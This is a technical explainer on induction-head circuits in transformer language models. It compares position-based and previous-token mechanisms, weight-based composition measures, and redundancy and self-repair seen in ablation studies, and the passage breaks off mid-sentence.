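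The two routes should behave differently when A has occurred more than once. If A occurred at positions 7 and 15, the duplicate-token head splits its attention between them and copies the average of p₇ and p₁₅. After the shift, the query matches positions 8 and 16 only half as strongly as it would match a single target. As an invented example, suppose a full match scores 8 and 98 other positions score 0. The two targets then score 4 each and together receive 53% of the attention. In the standard route, both targets are full matches and together receive 98%. This example ignores the rescaling of the stream between layers, which could restore some of the lost strength, but it suggests that the position-based route works less well the more often a token has already appeared.

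### The evidence in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues write only that they have "seen evidence" of the mechanism in GPT-2. They do not name the heads, show their attention patterns or report an ablation. The evidence could not have come from their own models, which do not add positions to the residual stream. Ji-An and colleagues cite earlier work for both routes and do not test which one GPT-2 uses. They are interested in the position-based route because it resembles a model of how people recall lists of words, in which a slowly changing context takes the place of position.

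In the smallest GPT-2 model, head 5.1 had the highest matching score on repeated random tokens. Most of its attention went to the token after the earlier occurrence, as expected. But its scores before the softmax were also higher for tokens within two positions of that occurrence than for tokens four or more positions away, and higher for tokens after it than before it. A position-based match would have this effect if neighbouring positions have similar embeddings. The standard route could also produce a similar pattern. If the previous-token head gives a little attention to tokens two or three places back, it leaves traces of A at positions 9 and 10, and the induction head will partly match those too.

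*The Communication Map of a Transformer* offers indirect evidence from GPT-2's weights. It uses the composition ratio of Elhage and colleagues to measure how well each component's output lines up with the inputs of every later component. For all five induction heads in the smallest GPT-2, the previous-token head 4.11 had the strongest K-composition of any earlier head, as expected from the standard route. But removing head 4.11 alone reduced the induction gain by only 1.9%, so the model must have other ways to supply the same information. These could include pointer arithmetic or other previous-token heads.

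The map also shows which heads read the position embeddings. Heads in layers 1 and 2 do so more than chance would predict, while nearly all heads in other layers do so less. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the position-based route, in which the induction heads, in layers 5 to 7, would read p₈ directly from the stream. The position-based route remains possible, because a layer's average can hide an exceptional head and earlier layers may have copied the position into other dimensions. Q-composition is also common in GPT-2, where about 61% of head pairs align better than chance through the queries, compared with 55% through the keys. However, alignment in the weights shows only that one head could read another's output, which it may not do on a given text.

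A more direct test would change only the copied position. Replacing p₇ with p₁₂ in the duplicate-token head's output at position 20 should move the induction head's attention from position 8 to position 13 if the model uses pointer arithmetic, and leave it at 8 if the model uses the standard route.

### Which position encodings make it possible

A head can copy a position only if the residual stream contains it, and whether it does depends on how the model encodes positions. GPT-2 adds learned position embeddings to the residual stream at the input. The small models of Olsson and colleagues and of Redwood Research use positions only to compute attention, so their heads have no position to copy.

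Rotary encoding, which the Pythia family of open language models uses, is similar in this respect. It rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so that the matching score depends on the distance between them:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top R(i-j)\, k_j$$

where R(i − j) is the rotation for a distance of i − j. This makes a previous-token head easy to build, since "one position back" is the same distance everywhere. It does not directly provide "one position after the earlier A". In the example that target is 12 positions back, but in another text it could be 3 or 300.

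The residual stream in a rotary model still contains positional information, because the layers produce some. *The Communication Map* estimates this information by running each model on 32 sequences, each with a start marker and 127 random tokens. It takes the stream from the middle of the model and averages it across sequences at each position. The tokens differ between sequences, so their contributions mostly cancel, and what remains depends on position.

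One likely source of this information is the rule that a head can attend only to its own and earlier positions. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the start marker receives a weight of 1/*t* at position *t*, so the head's output roughly encodes position. But the difference between adjacent positions soon becomes too small for pointer arithmetic, falling from 0.018 between positions 7 and 8 to 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. The averaging experiment shows that position can be recovered from the residual stream, but not that an induction head could use it to move forward by exactly one token.

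Wang and Sato (2025) state in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* that a three-layer transformer with no position encoding can perform induction. A first-layer head in such a model treats the tokens before it as an unordered collection. Swapping the tokens at positions 7 and 8 would not change its output at position 20, so it cannot single out the previous token. All information about order has to come from the causal mask, which lets later positions see more tokens. A natural use of the third layer would be to build a positional signal first and then run the usual two-layer circuit on top of it, in which case the model would still contain a previous-token head. The result also concerns only whether suitable weights exist, and a model might never find them in training.

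The encoding matters for ordinary previous-token heads too. With GPT-2's kind of encoding, a head can find the previous token by storing an association between each position and the one before it. In the idealised form that Wang and Sato take from Bietti and colleagues, its key matrix is

$$W_K = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

They restate a result that the strength of these associations falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after a single step of training. If the patterns to be learned are equally likely to begin at any position, the association at position 100 is about 11% as strong as the one at position 10, so the head would tend to miss patterns late in a sequence. With a simplified relative encoding, one association with "one position back" applies throughout the sequence with the same strength. However, the association attaches to tokens seen in training, so the head may not work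 on unfamiliar ones.

Pointer arithmetic needs a similar table in the forward direction, from *t* to *t* + 1, unless the rotation shortcut is available, so it may have the same weakness at late positions. The analysis makes strong simplifying assumptions, including random, nearly orthogonal embeddings, so it is better evidence about what is easy to learn than about any particular language model.

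### Deleting two directions from the stream

*The Communication Map* also reports an intervention that seems to show that induction depends on position. The experiment removes just two directions from the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest. It has three steps:

1. For every direction in the stream, add up how strongly the weights of all the attention heads and the embedding matrices read from it or write to it. Keep the ten leading directions.
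2. From these ten, choose the two with the highest ratio of positional to token information.
3. Remove both directions from the stream before every layer and before the logits.

For a direction *v* of length one, the ratio in step 2 is

$$\frac{\lVert \Pi^\top v \rVert^2 / \lVert \Pi \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_E^\top v \rVert^2 / \lVert W_E \rVert_F^2}$$

where W_E contains the token embeddings. Π contains the position embeddings in GPT-2 models, and the averages described above in Pythia models. Step 3 replaces each stream vector *x* with *x* − VVᵀ*x*, where the columns of V are the two chosen directions.

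The deletion destroyed between 82% and 96% of the induction gain, the fall in loss from the first to the second copy of a random block, in all six models tested. In the smallest GPT-2, the loss on the second copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89 nats, while the loss on the first copy hardly moved, from 12.56 to 12.84. The model had almost completely stopped copying. Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the gain. (A seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, is missing because even random deletions destroyed 60–98% of its gain.)

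The table compares the chosen pair with the two directions that account for most of the variation between positions, and with the two coordinates that have the largest activations, called outlier dimensions. Each entry gives the share of the induction gain destroyed, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Chosen pair | Main positional pair | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
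| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 31.3%, +0.4 | 57.5%, +4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 2.3%, +0.1 | 71.2%, +5.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 2.0%, +0.0 | −19.0%, +1.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 32.1%, +4.2 | 35.4%, +2.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 87.9%, +6.5 | 83.5%, +6.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 68.1%, +9.3 | 36.5%, +8.4 |

The damage to prediction of ordinary text is large. Even the smallest rise in loss, 1.3 nats, divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 3.7. Pythia-2.8B's rise of 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. Uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so after the deletion Pythia-2.8B almost certainly predicted ordinary text worse than a uniform guess. The failure of induction in a model this damaged is not very informative.

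Still, general damage to the model does not explain the whole effect. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the outlier dimensions harmed predictions on ordinary text about as much as removing the chosen pair did, but left more than 60% of the induction gain. In GPT-2 large, removing the outlier dimensions did slightly more harm on ordinary text than removing the chosen pair, and the model could still copy, with a loss of 0.46 nats on the second block. The induction gain went up because the loss rose more on the first block than on the second. The results for the GPT-2 models are thus reasonable evidence that the chosen directions matter especially for induction.

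The evidence from the other Pythia models is weaker. In Pythia-2.8B, both alternatives destroyed about as much of the gain with less damage to text. Pythia-160m was a poor subject because its loss on the second block was 9.79 nats before any deletion, only about one nat better than uniform guessing.

It is less clear that the chosen directions matter because they carry position. The selection rule assumes that induction is positional, so the fact that it selects positional directions doesn't support that assumption. If the model depended on most of its positional information, removing the main positional pair should have done serious harm, but in GPT-2 medium and large it removed only about 2% of the gain. The chosen pair also has little in common with the main positional pair. In GPT-2 large, the largest cosine between the planes they span is 0.16, where 1 would mean a shared direction.

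Position may still matter to induction despite this result. The main positional directions may distinguish early from late parts of the text, while weaker ones, which induction would need, distinguish position 7 from position 8. Alternatively, the chosen pair may affect induction for reasons unrelated to position. Both are among the ten directions that the attention heads use most, so many computations could depend on them. The best evidence for the positional interpretation is a check on Pythia-160m, where removing the two leading directions selected without regard to position destroyed 46% of the gain, compared with 95.8% for the chosen pair. This is a single comparison, on the model that copied worst.

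GPT-2's previous-token heads also need positional information to identify the token one place back, so removing that information from every layer would disable both the standard route through these heads and pointer arithmetic. Even a clear positional result would therefore not have shown that GPT-2 uses pointer arithmetic. Removing positions only from the induction heads' queries could distinguish the two, because the standard route doesn't use positions there.

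### Keys that already contain the previous token

Another way to avoid a previous-token head is to build its function into the architecture. The "smeared keys" of Olsson and colleagues do this with one extra learned number per head, α. Each key becomes a mixture of the original key at that position and the one before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The logistic function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1, and the first key in the sequence is unchanged. If σ(α) is 0.2, the key at position 8 is 20% the key for B and 80% the key for A. A query for A at position 20 therefore matches position 8. The values are not smeared, so the head copies only B.

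The mixing weight has to be fairly low for this to work well. The keys at positions 7 and 20 still contain A with a weight of 0.2. If a full match scores 8, position 8 scores 6.4 and these two positions score 1.6 each. With 97 other positions at 0, position 8 gets about 85% of the attention. At a weight of 0.5, all three positions would score the same, and the head would attend to each A as much as to B.

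With smeared keys, the sudden improvement in in-context learning appeared even in one-layer models and came earlier in training in deeper ones. Since standard two-layer models can already form induction heads, the earlier improvement suggests that learning to move the previous token into the key is part of what delays induction in standard models.

Smeared keys make the previous-token head unnecessary, but the induction head still needs the previous token in its keys. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for the large improvement in in-context learning. They rate the experiment as weak evidence about large models, which may have other mechanisms. The experiment is also no evidence that a standard transformer can do without previous-token heads, since it has no smeared keys.

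Short convolutions, which several recent designs for language models include, generalise the idea. A short convolution replaces a vector with a weighted sum of itself and a few vectors before it. Applied to keys, with a width of *w*, it gives

$$k'_j = \sum_{m=0}^{w-1} c_m\, k_{j-m}$$

Smeared keys are the case where *w* is 2 and the two weights add up to one. A width of 4 would give each key access to the three preceding tokens, which is enough for matches longer than one token. Many convolutions also have separate weights for each dimension. The key can then hold the current token in some dimensions and the previous token in others, which avoids the compromise over the mixing weight.

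The induction head can copy B cleanly if the convolution changes only the keys. If it also changes the values, the head may copy a blend of A and B unless some dimensions keep the current token separate. The smeared-key results make it plausible that models with short convolutions learn to use them for induction, but do not show that any particular design does.

These designs make attention patterns less reliable for finding the circuit. An induction head in such a model would still attend to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token, so the usual induction score would detect it. But a search for heads that attend one position back could find nothing, even though every key contained the previous token.

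## Several previous-token heads feeding several induction heads

Even in a standard transformer, where attention heads have to carry the previous token into the keys, more than one head can do this. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads in a small two-layer model and traced which induction heads each one feeds. Each could support at least one induction head without the other two, which contradicts the first claim of the two-head account. The results also weaken the third claim, because the induction heads' values depended heavily on first-layer heads that are not previous-token heads.

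### The task and the model

The task is induction with images. Each sequence has five tokens: an image, its label, a second image, its label, and one of the two images again. The model must predict the label that followed that image the first time. If letters stand for images and digits for labels, a sequence might be A 0 B 1 A, and the answer would be 0.

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with 1,600 classes and 20 drawings of each. Most of the experiments used 50 classes and one drawing per class, so the final image is an exact repeat. An image-recognition network with fixed weights turns each drawing into a vector. The five labels are reassigned for every sequence. A character with label 0 in one sequence may have label 3 in the next, so memorising which character goes with which label doesn't help the model.

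Five labels form ten pairs, of which the training data used eight. With 1,225 possible pairs of images, this gives

$$1{,}225 \times 8 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 78{,}400$$

training sequences. The three factors of two are for the order of the images, which image gets which label, and which image returns at the end. The two unused label pairs test whether the model can copy combinations it never saw in training, and a separate set of 100 characters tests whether it can match unfamiliar images. The trained model generalised well to both.

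The model has two attention-only layers with eight heads each, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and rotary position encoding. It also has layer normalisation, which many models built for interpretability lack. This rescales the residual stream before each layer. Only the final prediction counts towards the training loss. The trained model got 99.99% of the training sequences right.

Random guessing among the five labels would be right 20% of the time. A model that knows which two labels are in the sequence, but not which image each belongs to, would be right 50% of the time. Only accuracy above 50% shows that the model has matched the final image with its earlier copy.

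Singh and colleagues measure a head's induction strength as its attention from the final image to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction. Head 3 was the strongest, followed by heads 1 and 2. Heads are numbered from 0 to 7 in both layers, so "induction head 3" below always means head 3 of the second layer.

### Separating where heads attend from what they copy

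A first-layer head can influence the answer by writing to the output directly, changing where the second-layer heads attend, or changing what they copy. The direct effect was negligible. Deleting all the first layer's outputs while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values from an intact run lowered accuracy only to 99.98%.

To separate the other two effects, the researchers set the outputs of some first-layer heads to zero while holding either the patterns or the values fixed. When they held the patterns fixed (a pattern-preserving ablation), any loss of accuracy came from the values. When they held the values fixed, any loss came from the patterns, and so from the queries and keys, which the test does not separate. They had identified first-layer heads 1, 2 and 5 as previous-token heads from the heads' attention. The table gives the model's accuracy with all second-layer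 heads active.

| First-layer heads removed | Patterns held | Values held |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (1, 2, 5) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five (0, 3, 4, 6, 7) | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The first two rows show that the previous-token heads affect almost only where the induction heads attend, while the other five heads affect almost only what the induction heads copy.

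The 69.87% accuracy is still higher than expected if heads 1, 2 and 5 were the only source of previous-token information. It is well above 50%, so the damaged model could still match images to some extent. Accuracy was only 11% with all eight heads removed, so the other five must make a large difference to attention when the previous-token heads are missing. This difference does not show in the second row, where the previous-token heads are intact.

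A head does not need a clean previous-token pattern to help with matching in such a short sequence. Suppose a first-layer head averages all the tokens up to its own position. In A 0 B 1 A, image A makes up half of the average at label 0 and a quarter at label 1, so a query for A matches label 0 better. Image B makes up none of the average at label 0 and a quarter at label 1, so a query for B matches label 1 better. This would hardly work in a text of a thousand tokens, where each token's share of the average would be tiny. The task may therefore make it unusually easy for many heads to share the matching.

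### Which head feeds which

To trace individual connections, Singh and colleagues kept only one second-layer head active at a time. They first removed the first-layer heads one by one while holding the values fixed. Only the removal of head 2 had a strong effect, which would suggest that the model has one important previous-token head.

They then did the reverse and removed every first-layer head except one. Each of these tests measures a single path, from one first-layer head to the attention of one second-layer head. Several paths now had accuracies above 50%:

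- First-layer head 1 feeds induction head 3.
- First-layer head 2 feeds induction heads 1, 2 and 3.
- First-layer head 5 feeds induction heads 1 and 3.

Induction head 3 has three usable sources and induction head 1 has two. Only induction head 2 fits the claim of a single source. First-layer heads 2 and 5 also each feed more than one induction head.

Removing heads 1 and 5 individually had hidden their role because the remaining heads still supplied enough of the same information. As a hypothetical example, suppose that head 2 adds 4 to the matching score of the correct label and heads 1 and 5 add 1 each, while the wrong label has a score of 0. If an induction head attends only to these two labels, the correct one receives 99.8% of its attention. Removing head 1 lowers this to 99.3%, which would hardly affect accuracy, but removing head 2 lowers it to 88%. Removing heads one at a time would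 therefore identify only head 2, although the correct label still receives 73% of the attention with head 1 alone.

The strongest path, from first-layer head 2 to induction head 3, used two of the sixteen heads and was 90% accurate. The test held the values fixed, and those values contained the output of all eight first-layer heads. The 90% therefore measures how well head 2 alone can direct induction head 3's attention, not whether the two heads can do the whole task without the others. With the first layer intact, induction head 3 alone reached about 98%, so the other first-layer heads added about eight points through their effect on attention.

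A single previous-token head can be enough if a model has no others, as in the one-head-per-layer models of Bietti and colleagues. With eight heads in the first layer, training seems to divide this function among several heads. Singh and colleagues trained their model from three random starting points, and several previous-token heads formed each time. They describe the detailed wiring of only one network, so the number of paths, six in that network, may well differ in others.

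### What the other first-layer heads add to the values

Deleting first-layer heads 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 while holding the attention patterns fixed reduced accuracy to 34.27%. The induction heads still attended to the correct label, and its embedding was still in the residual stream, so accuracy should not have fallen if they copied only that embedding, as the two-head account holds. The drop reflects V-composition, in which an earlier head's output changes what a later head copies. First-layer head 6 contributed the most to V-composition.

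Removing all eight heads left accuracy at 55%, higher than when only these five were removed. So when the five were missing, the model did better without its previous-token heads. A likely reason is that a previous-token head writes image A into the stream at label 0. The induction head needs A there for its key, but its value matrix reads the same stream and may pick up some of A along with the label. In the intact model, the other five heads presumably strengthen the label's contribution enough to outweigh this. In single-head tests with the attention patterns held fixed, removing a previous-token head also sometimes improved accuracy, which Singh and colleagues attribute to interference with the values.

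Some of the drop may have occurred because the researchers used zero ablation, which also deletes any constant part of the heads' output. Mean ablation would show how much.

The ablations also do not show what information the five heads carry. A head that attends to its own position at label 0 would write a transformed copy of the label, so the value would still depend only on the attended token. In Redwood Research's model, allowing for such copies raised recovery for the values from 90% to 97%. The claim that the value comes directly from the embedding is clearly wrong for this model, but the value may still depend only on the identity of the attended token. One could test this by forcing head 6 to attend only to its own position and checking whether accuracy drops.

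V-composition on this scale may not be typical. Singh and colleagues contrast it with the results of Olsson and colleagues, and the weights of GPT-2 small also suggest that it is unusual. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that 65% of GPT-2 small's head pairs align through the values less than chance would predict, and only 25% align more. The other six models in the study also each had more pairs below chance than above. Still, 25% of GPT-2 small's pairs is more than 2,000 pairs, so the low average does not rule out V-composition within its induction circuit.

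### Reading the wiring from the weights

Path-by-path ablation requires a separate test for every pair of heads. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, needs only the weights. Singh and colleagues used a simplified version to see whether it would recover the same wiring. For K-composition from a first-layer head *h₁* to a second-layer head *h₂*, it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_K^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_O^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

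Scores for Q- or V-composition use the query or value matrix in place of the key matrix. The scores showed the strongest connections, including those from first-layer head 2 to the keys of induction heads 1 and 3, and from first-layer head 6 to the values of induction head 3. The rest of the pattern was noisy, and the researchers found it much harder to interpret than the ablations.

Part of the trouble is what the score measures. *The Communication Map* proves that its square is a weighted average:

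$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here θ is the angle between a direction that the later head reads and a direction that the earlier head writes. The weight *p* is the share of the later head's total squared strength that lies in the direction it reads, and *q* is the same share for the direction the earlier head writes. A few strong directions can therefore dominate the score. Suppose the later head has 99% of its squared strength in one direction and 1% in another. An earlier head that writes only in the first direction has a *C²* of 0.99, and one that writes only in the second has a *C²* of 0.01. The head that writes in the second direction could still have a considerable effect if its output is large enough on real inputs.

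The simplified score above also gives full weight to any direction that the key matrix reads but no query matches, even though such a direction cannot affect attention. The original version avoids this by using the combined query-key matrix, so the comparison by Singh and colleagues is somewhat unfair to weight-based methods in general.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a measure that ignores strength altogether. It treats the directions that a head writes as one subspace and the directions that another head reads as a second, and sums the squared cosines of the angles between them:

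$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where *m* is the dimension of a head. If the two subspaces share exactly three dimensions and are otherwise at right angles, the projection kernel is 3. For GPT-2 small it can range from 0 to 64, and two random subspaces would average about 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the projection kernel with the composition score on the two strongest previous-token heads and two strongest induction heads of another two-layer, attention-only model. Both previous-token heads had a large projection kernel with the keys of the top induction head, but only one had a large composition score. The composition score alone would therefore suggest that one previous-token head feeds the induction head, while the projection kernel suggests that both do, a pattern like the one Singh and colleagues found by ablation. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not test by ablation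 whether the induction head uses both.

The projection kernel has the opposite bias, since it weights directions that a head barely uses as much as those it uses heavily. Scores from either measure are also hard to interpret in small models. If the heads in Singh and colleagues' model have eight dimensions each, Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula for random subspaces implies that the overlap between unrelated heads varies by about 15% around its average. In GPT-2 small, it varies by about 2%. Chance alignments could therefore account for some of the noise in the small model's scores.

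### A leading source in GPT-2

The weights of GPT-2 small suggest that one previous-token head is the main source for several induction heads. In *The Communication Map*, the previous-token head 4.11 (also written L4H11) ranks first for K-composition with all five induction heads.

But a head with a score of 0.20 ranks first whether the next score is 0.19 or 0.05, and only the second case would suggest a dominant source. The ranking may also depend on how one measures composition. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that standard ways of simplifying a model's weights change the composition score substantially, even though they leave the model's output unchanged. Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the composition score's ranking for keys had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the projection kernel's. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation was −0.11. Selecting pairs that are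 high on at least one measure tends to lower the correlation by itself, but the result is still a reason not to rely heavily on exact positions at the top.

Head 4.11 and another previous-token head, 5.6, both have high projection kernel scores with the keys of induction heads. Head 5.6 cannot feed the induction heads in layer 5, such as 5.1, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. Head 4.11 may therefore rank first for those heads partly because it is in an earlier layer.

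High K-composition scores with many later heads are not specific to induction either. Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for the heads whose output overlaps most with the keys of later heads in general. Head 4.11 was among the top five, but head 4.7 ranked first, and it mostly attends to its own position. Such a head passes on information about the current token, so strong K-composition does not by itself show that a head supplies information about the previous token. Head 4.11 may rank high for the induction heads partly because many later heads can read its output.

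The weights also show only which heads could communicate directly. GPT-2's attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Previous-token information could pass through a feed-forward layer on its way to an induction head, and a score between two heads would not capture that path.

Ablation provides the strongest evidence against a single dominant source. *The Communication Map* groups GPT-2's heads by how strongly their weights connect them, and one group of 30 contains 4.11 and all five induction heads. It describes the 25 members that are not induction heads, including 4.11, as "individually near-inert", which implies that removing 4.11 alone does little damage. 4.11 may still matter, since knocking out one head also missed heads 1 and 5 in the small model. Most plausibly, 4.11 is the main source in a group whose members can largely replace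 one another.

Applying the small model's path test to GPT-2 could show how much head 4.11 can do alone. The test would remove the other previous-token heads and hold the induction heads' values fixed, so that damage to copying does not affect the result. If most of the induction gain survived, 4.11 would be sufficient and the others would be redundant. A large loss would mean that the induction heads need several previous-token heads at once.

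## Why removing one head often changes little

Removing heads one at a time failed to reveal two of the three previous-token heads in Singh and colleagues' small model, and it can miss induction heads in the same way. Removing one head may have little effect because of plain redundancy, or because of compensation, in which other parts of the model change their output and make up for some of the loss. The difference matters because compensation alters the circuit under study. There is good evidence of plain redundancy among induction heads in one small model, but nearly all the evidence for compensation comes from other kinds of head.

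### Redundancy without any change in behaviour

In the earlier example of four induction heads that each add 5 to the correct token's logit, the damage depends heavily on how many heads are already gone. With *n* heads active and 49,999 rival tokens at a logit of 0, the probability of the correct token is

$$P = \frac{e^{5n}}{e^{5n} + 49{,}999}$$

| Active heads | Correct logit | Probability | Loss (nats) | Loss added by the latest removal |
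|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | |
| 3 | 15 | 98.5% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 10 | 31% | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.3% | 5.82 | 4.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.002% | 10.82 | 5.00 |

The four heads are identical, and none changes its behavior when another is removed. Yet removing the last head lowers the probability about 330 times as much as removing the first, because the probability is already close to 1 with three heads and a fourth can hardly raise it.

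The small effect of the first removal therefore doesn't show that any one head is enough. In this example even two are not.

How much a removal appears to matter depends heavily on the measure. Each removal lowers the correct token's logit by exactly 5, so measuring logits would show that every head contributes. Accuracy reveals even less than probability does. The correct token has the highest logit as long as at least one of the four heads is active, so accuracy would stay at 100% until the last head is removed. In a real model, the competing tokens' logits vary and accuracy would drop at some point, but the drop might be sudden and come late in the sequence of removals.

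How dispensable a component looks also depends on the margin by which the model prefers its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied this with groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. For one question, copying in the neurons' activations from a simpler question changed the answer from "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4 logits, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was true in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger margin. The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, but it is what one would expect if small interventions often fail to overcome a large margin.

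### Removing one induction head, or all but one

Singh and colleagues ran knock-out and keep-one tests on the eight second-layer heads of their image-labelling model. Removing head 3, the strongest induction head, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. (The chart caption gives a drop of 1%, while the main text puts the remaining accuracy at around 98%.) Removing any other head had almost no effect. From these removals alone, head 3 seems to matter slightly and the other seven not at all.

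The keep-one tests gave very different results. Head 3 alone was about 98% accurate, failing on 1,553 of the 78,400 sequences. Head 2 alone reached 75% and head 5 reached 65%, where choosing randomly between the two labels would give 50%. Across 40 heads from five random initialisations, those with greater induction strength did better alone. This attention-based measure was therefore a better guide to what a head could do than the knock-out test.

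Head 3 alone performed about as well as the other seven heads together. This redundancy is stronger than in the four-head example, where no single head can do the task.

Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive, meaning that each head pushes the output toward the right answer and its push adds to those of the others instead of depending on them. To check this, they switched the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, first with head 3 included and then without it. The loss fell at every step both times. This shows that each added head helps, but not that the heads' effects sum exactly, since the loss is not proportional to the logits. A stricter test would compare the logit change from a group of heads with the sum of the changes from its members.

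All eight heads in this model are in the last layer, so none of them can read another's output. Removing head 3 leaves the outputs of the other seven unchanged, and only the rescaling before the model's output can compensate. The small knock-out effects must therefore come mostly from redundancy rather than compensation.

Singh and colleagues also asked whether the weaker heads had specialised in the sequences that head 3 got wrong. Head 5's accuracy fell from 65% to 56% on those sequences, which suggests that they are simply harder. But the heads did seem to divide the copying to some extent. When the researchers forced each head to attend only to the correct label, head 3 made most of its few remaining mistakes on two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 copied those two almost perfectly.

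The intact model failed on only about eight sequences, so adding the other heads corrected nearly all of head 3's 1,553 errors, even though some of those heads were less reliable than usual on the sequences head 3 got wrong.

### Heads that change when others are missing

The best-known examples of compensation come from a different task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Several name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The study also found backup name-mover heads, which do not normally copy the name but start to when an experimenter knocks out the name movers. The same circuit contains induction heads, but their role is to help detect that "John" has appeared twice, as the duplicate-token heads do.

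Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the logit for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than the logit for "John", and removing the three main name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The final softmax cannot explain the small change, because the margin is a difference between logits, which are computed before that softmax.

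In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind found similar behaviour in a larger model and named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of a component's importance:

- The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed.
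- The total effect is how far that logit moves when one replaces the component's output and lets all later layers respond.

In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the output of a whole attention layer was replaced with its output on other prompts. The test used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. In most layers, the total effect on the leading token's logit was smaller than the loss of the layer's direct contribution, even though a removal can also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The feed-forward layers near the end, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

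One proposed cause of compensation is dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But DeepMind's model compensates even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect:

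$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is replaced, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured self-repair for every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, and on smaller samples in several other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

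The researchers also doubt that the backup name movers are strictly backups. On more varied text, these heads sometimes move names even when no head has been removed. They also started moving names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the earlier name movers read. Perhaps both groups respond to the same signal in the stream, and the earlier heads normally remove it after moving the name. Removing the earlier heads would then leave the signal in place for the later heads to respond to, without any part of the model detecting a failure.

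### Rescaling and released opposition

Some self-repair comes only from the rescaling of the residual stream before the logits, which divides the stream by a factor *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream and so gives a smaller factor, *S′*. If only this factor responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

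Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio *S/S′* is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, and the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

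A model can also appear to repair itself when removing a head stops a later component from counteracting it. Suppose a head adds 5 to the correct logit and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Without the head, the later component no longer subtracts 2, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5. The self-repair formula gives 2, although no other component has taken over the head's function. It would also give 2 if a backup head's contribution rose from 0 to 2. Rushing and Nanda found the first of these patterns, which they call anti-erasure, in small sets of feed-forward neurons that differed from one prompt to the next.

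Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works in roughly this way. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually changed these neurons' activations from the value for the correct answer to the value for the opposite one, rather than deleting the neurons. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions in the network contributed to the answer.

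If a backup switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. The contributions instead followed a straight line:

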